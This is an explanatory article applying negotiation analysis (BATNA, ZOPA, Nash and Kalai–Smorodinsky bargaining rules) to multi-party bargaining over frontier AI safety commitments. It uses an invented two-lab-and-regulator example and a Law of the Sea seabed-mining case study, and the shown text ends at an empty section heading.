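# BATNA and the zone of possible agreement in multi-party deals over frontier AI safety commitments

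## BATNA, reservation value and the zone of possible agreement

Negotiation analysis is a method for working out which deals a group of parties could accept, and for advising one of them, or a mediator, on how to reach a good one. The Harvard mathematician and decision theorist Howard Raiffa first set it out in full in 1982. A party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is the best course open to it if it refuses the deal at hand. Its reservation value is what that course is worth to it, and this is the least it will accept from a deal. The zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, is the set of deals that every required party values at least as much as its BATNA.

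Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of their time, and labs are the companies that develop them. A safety commitment is a promise by a lab or a state about how it will test, secure, report on, release or pause such models. Labs bargain over these promises with regulators, who can offer legal certainty or threaten stricter rules. Labs also bargain with each other, because one that slows down alone may fall behind. States bargain with each other over limits that none wants to bear alone. Little published work explicitly applies negotiation analysis to these bargains. The parties rarely disclose their reservation values, the least they would accept, so outsiders nearly always have to infer them from what the parties said and did.

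### One buyer and one seller

Raiffa's course at Harvard Business School began with a simulated house sale, which he described in a 1983 lecture printed in *International Negotiation* (Bendahmane and McDonald 1984). About twenty young people with psychological problems live in a halfway house in Somerville, Massachusetts, and would like to move somewhere larger and quieter. A developer wants the land. Students play the two roles in pairs. The seller's confidential instructions set a minimum price of $300,000, and the buyer's set a maximum of $550,000, because above that price he can do better elsewhere.

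Those two figures are the reservation values, and the ZOPA is the range between them. Compared with no deal, a price p gains the seller p − $300,000 and the buyer $550,000 − p, so their gains always total $250,000. A settlement at $400,000 gives the seller $100,000 of that and the buyer $150,000. If the seller's reservation value had been $600,000, no price would have suited both.

The ZOPA doesn't determine where inside it the parties will settle. Raiffa was surprised by how much the results varied, since pairs with identical instructions might settle at $325,000, $400,000 or $500,000. Some sellers misunderstood and accepted $275,000, which was below their own minimum. Others got $575,000, which was above the buyer's maximum.

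To set a reservation value, a party has to estimate what its BATNA, the course of action it would take without a deal, is worth as a number. *A Positive Theory of Legal Negotiation* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a lawsuit in which the plaintiff's alternative to settling is a trial. A 75% chance of winning $100,000 has an expected value of $75,000, which the plaintiff then adjusts for the cost of the trial and any dislike of risk. If the trial would cost $20,000 (a figure added for illustration), he should accept any settlement above $55,000, or somewhat less if he is risk-averse. A lab valuing its alternative to a safety commitment makes the same calculation, but with inputs that are much harder to estimate, such as the chance of a stricter law next year or the losses from falling behind a rival.

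Raiffa chose the house sale for its simplicity. Each side is unified, and they negotiate only over money, with no link to any other negotiation. The talks are private, nobody faces a deadline or has to ratify the result, and the courts will enforce the contract. The only threat is to walk away. Bargaining over AI safety commitments usually violates most of these conditions. A concession to one regulator can become the next regulator's opening demand, much as Raiffa imagined a concession to the Philippines affecting later talks with Turkey and Spain. Many safety commitments are also voluntary statements that no court would enforce.

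### Several parties and several issues

Number the parties from 1 to n. A package x is a deal that settles several issues together: which tests a lab runs, say, who sees the results, and how long a release must wait. Write v_i(x) for what package x is worth to party i, and r_i for party i's reservation value. Then

ZOPA = { x : v_i(x) ≥ r_i for every required party i }.

A required party is one whose refusal stops the deal. Each party measures value on its own scale, and the definition of the zone of possible agreement doesn't require comparing these scales. Making a party no longer required removes a condition the deal must meet, which tends to widen the zone. But the deal may then be worth less to the remaining parties, because it binds fewer of those they were worried about.

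Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) recommends that, to put numbers on v_i, the parties first draw up a template together, listing the issues and the possible resolutions of each. Each party then scores the template privately. The simplest method assigns points to each resolution and adds them up. This works when the value of one issue does not depend on how another is resolved, but with safety commitments it often does. For example, a rival's promise to pause training is worth little without a way to verify that the rival is keeping it, so the points for the pause and for verification cannot simply be added.

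Packages matter because a gain on one issue can offset a loss on another. Suppose a lab and a regulator each value having no deal at 0. One proposal is worth 5 to the lab and −3 to the regulator, so the regulator refuses it. Another is worth −2 to the lab and 4 to the regulator, so the lab refuses it. Together they are worth 3 to the lab and 1 to the regulator, so both can sign. If the package must also include a clause worth 1 to the lab and −2 to the regulator, the regulator's total falls to −1 and the ZOPA disappears. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines such moves across international cases and finds that adding or subtracting issues can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a ZOPA. It also warns that added issues bring complexity, cost and unforeseen connections, which the sums above leave out.

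A joint gain is a change to a deal that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from x to y is a joint gain if v_i(y) ≥ v_i(x) for every party and v_i(y) > v_i(x) for at least one. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no joint gain remains. In the house sale, every price in the zone is Pareto-efficient, since any change in price helps one side at the other's expense. When a deal covers many issues, an agreement in the zone can be inefficient. Raiffa showed this with an exercise in which students negotiated a contract between a city and its police union, covering starting and maximum salaries, holidays, the number of two-man patrol cars and the fate of fourteen suspended officers. In one pair, both the city and the union negotiator scored higher than their counterparts in another pair, so the second pair had signed a contract that both of them could have improved. Raiffa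 saw more of this waste when problems were harder and vaguer.

Efficiency is still a weak standard, because a Pareto-efficient deal can give nearly everything to one party. A fair deal can also be inefficient.

### Where joint gains come from

Raiffa held that "differences beget joint gains", which runs against the common advice to look for common ground. David Lax and James Sebenius developed the method after him. In an article adapted from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*, they advise negotiators to list the ways in which the parties differ.

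Differences in priority are the most familiar source of room for agreement. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai peninsula, no boundary line satisfied both. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they eventually agreed on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag. Similarly, a lab may care most about a predictable release date and a regulator about seeing the model early.

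Parties may also hold different forecasts. Lax and Sebenius describe an entrepreneur who expects her company to grow fast and a buyer who doubts it, so no fixed price suits both. The buyer can pay a sum now and more later if the company does well. She values the later payment highly because she expects to receive it, and he thinks it will cost him little. This payment is a contingent term, one whose content depends on a later event. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, gives the negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind's formula for such promises: "If this happens, then we do this or that."

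In an oil venture from Raiffa's supplement, two parties can both expect to gain from changing how they share the proceeds, solely because they disagree about the odds. George holds the right to drill at a site and is short of cash. Lloyd is a speculator who might share the risk. They agree on what each outcome would pay but not on how likely it is. George puts the chance of the best outcome, a gain of $200,000, at 10%, and Lloyd puts it at 5%. George puts the chance of an abandoned attempt that loses $20,000 at 13%, and Lloyd puts it at 20%. Starting from any plan for sharing the proceeds, they could give George $10,000 more of the big gain and have him bear $5,000 more of the small loss. By his own probabilities, George's expected gain from this change is 0.10 × $10,000 − 0.13 × $5,000 = $350. By Lloyd's probabilities, Lloyd's expected gain is 0.20 × $5,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $500.

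Some economists don't count gains like this as real improvements, since George and Lloyd cannot both be right about the odds. This disagreement can cause a practical problem in safety deals. A lab that is confident in its model may see little downside in promising to pause if the model fails a danger test, while a worried regulator may value that promise highly. If the model does fail, the promise becomes a heavy burden for the lab just when the regulator needs it to comply.

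George and Lloyd also differ in their attitudes to risk. A dry hole would cost $70,000, which George can hardly afford, so he would like Lloyd to bear most of that loss and take a bigger share of the gains from a success in return. Raiffa measures what a risky share is worth to each man by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum he would find equally good. One sharing plan might have a certainty equivalent of $5,000 for George and $13,000 for Lloyd, while other plans would suit both of them better. If George refuses any plan worth less than $15,000 to him, an acceptable deal may still exist, but there is little room for one, and Raiffa remarks that the two may never find it.

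Differences in patience work in much the same way. Suppose one party discounts money due in a year at 20% and the other at 5%. If the patient party gives the impatient one $100 now in return for $110 in a year, it gains because it values the later payment at about $105. The impatient party also gains, because it values the $110 it will owe at about $92. Lax and Sebenius recommend this kind of exchange, in which the impatient side gets money early and the patient side gets more in total.

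### Origins, and the difference from game theory

Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term BATNA in *Getting to Yes* in 1981 (CRInfo, 2003). Game theorists already had the idea, which they called the "threat point" or "disagreement point". *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992) traces negotiation analysis back to Duncan Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), which raised doubts about how well game theory fitted actual bargaining, and to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It treats Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) as the first overall synthesis. Lax and Sebenius then made the approach systematic in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). Raiffa could also draw on his own experience as a negotiator. Between 1967 and 1972 he helped to negotiate the founding of the International Institute for Applied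 Systems Analysis, an East–West research institute, and he became its first director.

Game theory typically looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The usual analysis assumes that all the players are rational and know the rules and the stakes. Negotiation analysis, as Sebenius (1992) describes it in *Negotiation Analysis*, advises one side without assuming that the other is fully rational or that everyone knows what game they are playing.

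A bidding exercise in Raiffa's supplement shows the difference. Two firms, Maxco and Gambit, submit sealed bids for a prize that is equally likely to be worth nothing, $10 or $20. Only Gambit learns which. In equilibrium both firms pick their bids partly at random, and Maxco's expected return is zero. But when Raiffa's students played, many in Maxco's position bid $9 or $10. Against those bids, a Gambit who knows that the prize is worth $20 does best to bid a little over $10. An adviser to Gambit wants that figure, but it is only as reliable as the forecast of Maxco's bids. When the students saw the results and played again, many more Maxcos bid nothing, and the Gambits lowered their bids too.

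Since neither side knows the other's reservation value, analysts judge a move largely by how it changes the perceived ZOPA. In the halfway house example, if the seller convinces the developer that someone else has offered $450,000, the developer will believe the zone runs from $450,000 to $550,000, although the seller would still take $300,000. The price will probably rise. If the seller names a figure above $550,000, the developer may conclude that no deal is possible and leave, and both lose. This can happen even when both sides act rationally. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule out such failures when each side's value is private.

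### Corrections to the idea of a BATNA

The acronym BATNA spread much further than the theory behind it, and popular definitions of it became inaccurate. Sebenius (2017) tries to correct them in *BATNAs in Negotiation*. *Getting to Yes* describes a BATNA as what a party can obtain "without negotiating", but the best alternative to a deal with one party is often a better deal with another. If a lab is discussing model tests with one government, for example, its BATNA may be a looser arrangement with a second government. Sebenius therefore wants people to state a BATNA for a particular counterpart, class of deals and period of time.

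A more serious mistake is to define a BATNA as an outside option that does not depend on the other side. CRInfo's entry calls it the best a party can do "WITHOUT THEM". Sebenius replies that many parties cannot leave each other. A sole supplier and its only profitable customer will still have to deal with each other after talks fail, as will American West Coast shippers and the dockworkers' union. The shippers could in principle use the Panama Canal and the dockworkers could look for jobs elsewhere, but neither option is very practical. In such a case the BATNA may be to keep talking to the same counterpart and keep saying no. Sebenius imagines a firm whose finances improve with delay while the other side heads for bankruptcy. The firm's reservation value is the expected value of everything that would follow a refusal, including what the other side does next.

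This correction matters for AI because treating r_i as a fixed number that each party brings to the negotiation would miss most of the problem. A lab and its home country's regulator will meet again whether or not they reach a deal. Two states racing to build the same technology are tied together even more closely, because the value of refusal to each depends on what the other then builds.

Sebenius also argues that parties should consider their BATNAs before talks break down, not just as a last resort. They can improve their own alternatives, or worsen the other side's, both before and during the talks. He cites the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in a competing buyer at the outset was worth roughly 50%, compared with 1 or 2% for better haggling at the end. Every party has a BATNA, because whoever refuses a deal will do something next, even if that is going to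 jail. But a better alternative does not always mean a stronger bargaining position. Sebenius notes that telling a spouse that one has lined up an excellent replacement may well backfire.

He distinguishes three kinds of "no". A tactical no turns down an offer in the hope of a better one. A no to re-set turns it down to change the situation away from the table, for instance by filing a lawsuit or finding another partner, usually with the intention of returning. A final no means that the party has stopped expecting an acceptable deal and is taking its BATNA. The three can look identical to an outsider. When a lab publicly rejects a government's terms, observers can infer at most that the lab expected to do better by refusing at that time. The terms may still have met the lab's real minimum, and an observer who assumes they didn't will often conclude that no ZOPA exists when one does.

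### Why many parties make it harder

Unlike a two-party deal, a deal among several parties may go ahead after one refuses, so each party's reservation value depends on whether the others would proceed without it.

Suppose three labs are considering a form of restraint, such as delaying a risky type of model. In this invented example, each lab that restrains itself loses 4 and gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all three sign, each ends up with 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. If one refuses and the other two go ahead, the refuser gets 2 × 3 = 6 and loses nothing. Its reservation value is therefore 6, which is more than 5, so the three-lab deal falls outside the ZOPA. If its refusal would end the whole deal, its reservation value is 0, and the same deal falls inside the ZOPA.

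A party that stays out in this way is a hold-out. The other two labs might try to bring it in with a contingent term under which no lab's restraint begins until all three have signed. The hold-out has reason to doubt that they would keep to this term. If it refuses to sign, the other two would each get 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 by dropping the condition and going ahead, rather than nothing, and the hold-out can work this out too. Raiffa closed his 2003 book with problems that have the same structure, including overfishing and countries that want everyone else to cut greenhouse gases.

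A deal can fail even when every party would rather accept than refuse it, because some subgroup may prefer a deal of its own. Suppose three parties can share 120 if they all agree, any two can share 100 without the third, and a party on its own gets nothing. Every division of the 120 satisfies v_i(x) ≥ r_i, since each r_i is 0. But a division lasts only if each pair receives at least 100 between them. The three pairs' shares must then add up to at least 300, and since this counts every party twice, the parties need at least 150 in total. Only 120 is available, so some pair can always do better by leaving. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve upon the core, and here the core is empty. A deal among many parties must therefore lie in the ZOPA, but that may not be enough. Raiffa said that negotiations like this one defy prediction. The number of possible groups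 also grows quickly with the number of parties, and ten parties can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

Separate talks also affect one another. Raiffa's chapter on coalitions ends with advice to a party in two negotiations at once, each of which sets the BATNA for the other. If two allied states can sign a testing agreement between themselves, that agreement becomes the alternative to which both will compare any wider treaty. This makes the list of parties a choice, and Sebenius's 1983 paper analyses adding and subtracting parties in much the same way as adding and subtracting issues.

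Finally, the members of a party seldom all want the same thing. The Pacific Maritime Association, which sought a deal on new technology with the dockworkers' union in 1999, consisted of 72 shipping lines and terminal operators, according to the Ivey Business Journal's *How no deal options can drive great deals*. Raiffa guessed that Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated over the Panama Canal for the United States, spent 95% of his effort on conflicts inside his own government. An AI lab has investors, a board and researchers who may resign, and each of them may put a different value on the same commitment. Using one v_i and one r_i for the whole company assumes that it has already settled these disagreements.

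## A worked example with two labs and a regulator

This is an invented case with invented numbers. A leading lab (L), a following lab (F) and a regulator (R) are negotiating over three measures, and a deal can include or omit each one:

- T: the government tests new models before release.
- I: the labs share reports of dangerous incidents with each other and with the regulator.
- S: labs that comply with the deal get a safe harbour, a legal shield that limits their liability if a model causes harm.

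Testing hurts L the most, because a delay shortens its lead. Incident reports burden F the most, because it has fewer staff to write them. Both labs want the safe harbour. R wants testing and reports but dislikes the safe harbour, which would make it harder for victims to win compensation. Each party adds up its scores for the measures in a package. Having no deal is worth 0 to everyone, so each party refuses any package that gives it a negative total.

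| Package | L | F | R | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration with no terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| T | −30 | −15 | 40 | L and F |
| I | −10 | −20 | 30 | L and F |
| S | 35 | 25 | −25 | R |
| TI | −40 | −35 | 70 | L and F |
| TS | 5 | 10 | 15 | nobody |
| IS | 25 | 5 | 5 | nobody |
| TIS | −5 | −10 | 45 | L and F |

The labs would reject testing (T) or incident reports (I) alone, and the regulator would reject the safe harbour (S) alone, so the parties cannot agree on any single measure. The safe harbour is valuable enough to the labs to outweigh the burden of testing or of incident reports, but not both. The ZOPA therefore contains three packages: TS, IS and a declaration with no terms.

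The empty declaration is in the zone only because it leaves the parties no better or worse off than no deal. Replacing it with either TS or IS is a joint gain, because all three parties would do better. Switching between TS and IS, however, always leaves someone worse off. Moving from TS to IS gives L 20 more points, but F loses 5 and R loses 10. Both packages are Pareto-efficient, and the parties still have to choose between them.

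### Choosing between the two packages

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for such choices. The parties take the deal with the highest product of gains over having no deal. Nash treated two bargainers, but the formula extends to any number, and for three it is

(v_L(x) − r_L) × (v_F(x) − r_F) × (v_R(x) − r_R).

TS scores 5 × 10 × 15 = 750 and IS scores 25 × 5 × 5 = 625, so TS ranks higher under the rule. For a given total gain, the product is larger when the parties share the gain more evenly, and IS gives most of it to L.

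Nash didn't pick the product for its balance, however. He started from conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

- The outcome is Pareto-efficient.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results. Nash read this as equal bargaining skill.
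- The units in which a party keeps its scores make no difference. If L doubled all its scores, the two products would become 1,500 and 1,250, and TS would still win.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. If a court ruled out IS, they would still take TS.

Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, and that the bargainers can agree to draw lots between deals, which makes the set of possible outcomes convex. Eight yes-or-no packages do not form a convex set, so Nash's proof doesn't strictly apply to them. If the parties could toss a coin between TS and IS, their expected gains would be 15, 7.5 and 10, and the product would be 1,125, higher than for either package alone.

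A different rule, adding up the gains, favours IS by 35 to 30, but it treats a point for L as equal to a point for R. If R's points counted triple, TS would win by 60 to 45. Adding up the gains makes more sense when the parties can pay each other in money. Starting from IS, L could then give 7 to F and 12 to R, leaving all three better off than under TS, at (6, 12, 17). But a lab that paid its regulator to drop testing would probably be breaking the law.

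Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected to Nash's fourth condition and reached a different rule. It divides each party's gain by the most that party could gain from any deal acceptable to everyone, then selects the deal whose smallest fraction is largest. The best available gains are 25 for L, 10 for F and 15 for R. Among the eight packages, the rule selects IS, which gives every party at least a third of its best gain, while TS gives L only a fifth. An egalitarian rule, which compares deals only by their smallest gain, produces a tie at 5.

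L's and R's negotiators could therefore each cite a different respectable theory of fairness. Sebenius notes that negotiation analysts tend to play down such solutions and the search for a single right outcome. The Nash product gives R an argument for TS, but it poorly predicts what L will accept when L knows that IS is also possible.

### Changing the alternatives

Suppose a foreign regulator offers to share its test results with R if these talks fail. R's no-deal value rises from 0 to 10, so R now refuses both IS, which gives it 5, and the empty declaration. That leaves only TS, which R prefers to IS, even though R's view of each measure hasn't changed. This assumes that signing anything, even a declaration with no terms, means giving up the alternative. If R could sign the declaration and still get the foreign test results, it would have no reason to refuse.

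Now suppose another country also offers to host L under lighter rules, which raises L's no-deal value to 10. L refuses TS because it gives L only 5, and R still refuses IS, so the zone is empty.

The zone of possible agreement is empty partly because the parties can only include or omit each measure. A coin toss between TS and IS would give L 15, F 7.5 and R 10, which meets all three minimums. The parties could also keep the safe harbour but apply testing to half of the new models and reporting to half of the types of incident, which would give the same totals if it also halves the scores for T and I. Negotiators who find no acceptable package may need to divide an issue more finely before they conclude that no deal exists.

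R could also act on the labs' alternatives. Suppose that if the talks fail, R can pass a law that leaves R with 10, L with −10 and F with −12. The law is milder than compulsory testing and reporting together, which would cost the labs 40 and 35. The labs will now accept some losses to avoid it, and the zone contains two packages:

| Package | L | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, so R passes the law | −10 | −12 | 10 |
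| TS | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| TIS | −5 | −10 | 45 |

Both labs previously refused TIS, the full set of measures. They would now sign it, though it leaves them worse off than they were before R had the law available.

R would push for TIS, which is worth 30 points more to it than TS. The Nash rule still selects TS, because TS has the larger product of gains over the new no-deal values. The parties gain 15, 22 and 5 under TS, for a product of 1,650. They gain 5, 2 and 35 under TIS, for a product of 350.

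The threat works because R would pass the law, since doing so leaves R with 10 instead of 0. If the political fight over the law would leave R with −5, R would do better not to pass it. Labs that knew this would treat their no-deal values as 0 and refuse TIS.

### Changing the reports

The example so far assumes that the parties know each other's scores. In the next case, all the no-deal values are 0 again, and each party knows only its own scores and what the others claim about theirs.

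L says that testing would reduce its payoff by 40 points, when the true figure is 30. TS then seems to be worth 35 − 40 = −5 to L, so the others conclude that L could never sign it. IS, L's favourite, is the only package with any terms that still looks acceptable. The false claim brings L 25 points instead of the 5 it would get from TS.

R can exaggerate too. If only R does so, by saying that the safe harbour would reduce the deal's value to it by 35 instead of 25, IS seems to be worth −5 to R and the parties settle on TS. But if both L and R exaggerate, L seems unable to accept TS and R seems unable to accept IS.

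| | R is truthful about S | R claims that S costs 35 |
|---|---|---|
| L is truthful about T | TS or IS | TS |
| L claims that T costs 40 | IS | only the empty declaration |

The parties then sign a declaration with no terms, or sign nothing, even though all of them would actually accept either of two better packages. Each exaggeration would have helped the party making it if its counterpart had been honest. Real AI declarations often have weak terms too, but readers can't tell from the texts whether the signatories missed a stronger deal by exaggerating or never had one available.

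A party can also gain by misreporting its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and an applicant country negotiating over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the applicant wants to be high. If neither side minds risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If only the applicant dislikes risk, so that a tariff of t is worth √t to it, the rule sets the tariff at 1/3. A cautious applicant therefore does better to pretend that risk doesn't bother it. A lab that dreads a lawsuit has the same reason to hide that fear when it bargains for a safe harbour.

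Parties can try to work out each other's scores from their behaviour. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents in a larger game of the same kind, about building a sports facility. The game has six parties and five issues, and only 3 of its 720 possible packages satisfy everyone. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 negotiated for up to 24 rounds without seeing each other's scores. With ordinary prompting, they ended with a deal that satisfied all six parties in 37% of 500 runs. When every agent kept a running estimate of the others' preferences, based on the packages they proposed, the figure rose to 56%. Adding evidence from what the others said raised it to 62%.

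Most of the improvement came from observing offers. The method also assumes that statements are broadly truthful, so a claim like L's would mislead it.

Raiffa suggested that each side confide its scores to a neutral analyst. The analyst would ask for truthful answers but not necessarily complete ones, since parties often want to keep their minimums private. He also proposed that, after the parties sign a deal, the analyst look for another deal they all prefer. The signed deal then serves as each party's minimum, so nobody has to disclose their original one.

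If L, F and R signed the empty declaration and then gave the analyst their true scores, the analyst could show them that TS and IS are both improvements on it. But L would still be tempted to overstate the cost of testing, because that would steer the analyst towards IS.

### A lab that stays out

So far, every package has needed three signatures. Suppose instead that L and R can sign TS without F. F would gain 15 by staying out, because it could release models while L waited for its tests. Signing is worth only 10 to F, so F refuses. If L would then lose customers worth 8, TS is worth 5 − 8 = −3 to L. L refuses too, and everyone ends up with 0.

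F has miscalculated, since it could gain the 15 only if L and R went ahead without it. If F foresees that L will refuse, its alternative to signing is worth 0 and it should take the 10. L can help by making clear early that it will not sign alone. F will believe this because L would lose by signing alone. If L lost only 3 from F's absence, it would still gain 2 from signing with R, and F could safely stay out. In this example, L has more influence over F when it is more exposed to competition from F.

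R might also lose interest. It values testing at 40 points on the assumption that the government tests both labs' models, and testing only L's would presumably be worth less.

Another approach is to make signing more attractive. Suppose R offers F free help with preparing for the tests, which is worth 6 to F and lowers R's payoff by 4. With this help, TS is worth 5 to L, 16 to F and 11 to R. F now does better by signing than by staying out, even if it is sure the others would go ahead without it.

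### Where the scores would come from

Real negotiators don't arrive with a column of scores, so decision analysts obtain the scores by asking about trade-offs. Ralph Keeney and Raiffa applied this method to negotiation in *Structuring and Analyzing Values for Multiple-Issue Negotiations* (Keeney, 1991). In Raiffa's version, the analyst asks how much of one thing a party would need in return for giving up a certain amount of another.

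An analyst might use weeks of delay to L's next model as the common measure for L. L's managers say that accepting government testing would be as bad as a 12-week delay, and sharing incident reports as bad as a 4-week delay. They would accept a 14-week delay in return for the safe harbour. If the analyst sets testing at −30 points, each week is worth 2.5 points, so reports score −10 and the safe harbour scores +35, as in the table.

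The analyst can check these answers by asking the managers about a whole package. TIS would impose a burden on L equivalent to 16 weeks and bring a benefit equivalent to 14, so the managers should narrowly refuse it. If they say they would gladly sign, at least one earlier answer was wrong, or the measures affect each other's value.

*Integrative Analytical Assessment* (Chen and Underwood, 1988) describes a real use of such scoring. Talks between the electric utility Detroit Edison and its subsidiary Syndeco over a contract to read customers' meters had broken down. Detroit Edison wanted to pay 28 cents a reading, and Syndeco wanted 49.5 cents in the first year.

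The researchers interviewed fifteen people at the two companies. Representatives of each side then filled in workbooks, dividing 100 points among the things they cared about, and the researchers repeated the questions face to face to check for consistency. Detroit Edison put 40 of its points on the cost of a reading. Syndeco's top priorities, at 17 points each, were how it would be assigned routes and its freedom to use new technology. The analysis showed that both could gain if Syndeco charged less in return for more control over the work.

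The companies agreed on a contract the following year, and both credited the exercise with helping. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and Chen and Underwood, who ran the exercise, call it "only a modest success". A parent company and its subsidiary have good reasons to cooperate, while a lab that expects its regulator to learn its scores has much more reason to distort its answers.

Some objections can't be scored in points. For example, R might have no legal power to limit liability for deaths, whatever the labs offered. *PieArena* (2026), a study of AI agents in realistic negotiations, assigns a value of minus infinity to any outcome that a party will never accept, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for it.

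Even honest and careful scores can mislead when a party adds them up, because safety measures affect each other's value. The safe harbour protects labs that comply with the deal, but a deal with neither testing nor reporting gives them nothing to comply with. L's score of +35 for S alone is therefore hard to interpret.

Fairly small interactions would change the ZOPA. Suppose testing and incident reports need much of the same paperwork, so that doing both saves L 6 points and F 12. TIS is then worth 1 to L, 2 to F and 45 to R, and all three can sign it. Or suppose R learns about many incidents from lawsuits, which the safe harbour would discourage. If I and S together are then worth 6 points less to R than the sum of their separate values, the value of IS to R falls from 5 to −1 and R refuses it.

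An analyst can look for interactions by asking L's managers how long a delay they would accept in return for the safe harbour, first if the deal includes incident reports and then if it doesn't. If the two answers differ, adding up separate scores will give the wrong total for some packages. With only eight packages, the parties could avoid the problem by scoring each package as a whole, but in the sports facility game each party would have to score 720.

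## The Law of the Sea negotiations on seabed mining

From 1973 to 1982, more than 150 countries at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea tried to settle almost every question about the use of the oceans in a single treaty. Some of the hardest bargaining was over collecting metal-rich lumps, called nodules, from the deep ocean floor outside any country's waters, an industry that did not yet exist. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) analyses both the agreement on mining finance and its rejection by the United States. Sebenius had worked on the talks at the US Department of Commerce.

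In one region of the Pacific, the nodules are rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. According to *Deep Ocean Mining* (1978), a report to the US Congress, groups of mining companies had spent at least $140 million on the technology by mid-1978. They would need to invest another $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion to reach commercial operation.

### What each bloc could do without a treaty

The developing countries negotiated together as the Group of 77, which by then had more than 100 members. They regarded the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind and wanted an international authority to control mining and collect payments from it. The United States, Japan and several western European countries were home to the mining companies and wanted secure access at low cost. Naval powers wanted free passage for their ships, and coastal states wanted rights to the fish and oil within 200 miles of shore.

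The industrialised countries could license their own companies under national law, as the US Congress provided in 1980, and recognise each other's licences in a smaller "mini-treaty". But a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars wants a claim that other countries will respect. Congress's audit office, GAO (1982), found that investment had fallen markedly, mainly because the industry thought the draft treaty protected it too little. It also found that full implementation of the 1980 act depended on the treaty talks, so the talks themselves partly determined the American BATNA.

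The developing countries could not mine the nodules themselves, but they could withhold agreement on everything else. Lance Antrim, a member of the team that modelled the economics of mining, recounts the talks in *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (ed. Nyhart, 1985). He writes that the Group of 77 made a seabed settlement a condition of accepting the rest of the convention.

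Some people misjudged what they would have without a treaty. In *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (1983), the conference's last president, the Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh, recalls telling marine scientists about a proposed rule requiring a coastal state's consent for research in its waters. They were horrified because they compared the rule with their traditional freedom. Koh replied that this freedom was no longer available. Coastal states had been claiming wider and wider zones since 1945, so without the treaty the scientists would have no internationally accepted rules.

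### A shared model of a mine

Koh also chaired the group that had to decide what mining companies should pay. Few observers expected much from it. Negotiators could not use vague wording to cover a disagreement over a price, and any money for the international authority seemed to come at the companies' expense. The opening proposals were far apart. They were also hard to compare because each side made its own assumptions about how profitable mining would be.

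A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave them a way to do so. It began in a graduate thesis, as calculations that took more than a day by hand. The US oceans agency, NOAA, then paid for a computer version to help it plan regulations. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) describes the model's imaginary project, which handles 3 million tons of nodules a year for 25 years. A user could change almost 200 inputs, such as water depth or the price of nickel, and the program would recalculate equipment, costs, taxes and profits.

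Its main output was the internal rate of return. If C_t is the project's net cash flow in year t, negative during construction and usually positive afterwards, this is the rate r that solves

Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t = 0.

The internal rate of return is roughly the highest interest rate the project could pay on its capital and still break even. The program could also calculate the project's value at a chosen interest rate, but some observers feared that delegates would take that rate as an official view of a fair profit.

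In the baseline case, the company spent $493 million on capital equipment and about $100 million a year on operations, and earned $258 million a year. Changing one assumption at a time gave these returns:

| Assumption | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.1% |
| Revenue 25% higher | 24.5% |
| Revenue 25% lower | 9.5% |
| Nickel price 25% lower | 12.8% |
| Capital cost 25% higher | 15.0% |
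| Two-year delay between investment and production | 13.0% |

So two delegates could agree on all the engineering and still differ by 15 percentage points in their estimates of the return, only because they expected different metal prices.

### How rival delegations came to accept it

The US delegation first used the MIT model privately. *Supporting Negotiations* (Spector, 1993) recounts that American teams also used decision analysis for their own side in the 1970s, to prepare for talks on the Panama Canal, bases in the Philippines and oil tanker standards. But in late 1978 Elliot Richardson, who led the US delegation, recommended opening the MIT model to the whole conference.

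The Group of 77 had good reason to distrust a model that the American government had paid for. Church organisations hosted a Saturday workshop away from United Nations grounds, so that attending would not look like endorsement. The MIT team explained the model in detail and took questions from developing and developed countries and from the industry. Representatives of European mining companies criticised the model, partly because they disliked having an independent source of information about their operations. According to Antrim, their criticism and the team's replies helped convince developing countries that the model was not biased against them.

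Then Jens Evensen of Norway, whom developing countries respected as a mediator, asked the team to evaluate his proposal on payments, which the team had already tested. Evensen thanked the team for the results and said he would use them to revise his proposal. After that, the delegations accepted the model as a tool for the negotiations.

Their trust also had a technical basis. The team had estimated more than three quarters of the costs independently of the four main mining consortia, often by scaling up the known costs of ships, offshore oil equipment and metal refineries. The consortia, banks and government agencies had reviewed earlier drafts. Any delegation could read the full assumptions and have the team test its proposals.

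Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible for the seabed, complained in 1978 that the models rested on fictitious data and that delegates had become "mere spectators" at a contest among experts. His complaint about the data was fair, since no commercial mine existed. Antrim himself insists that negotiators should make the trade-offs rather than let a model choose the best deal for them.

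### Payments that rise with success

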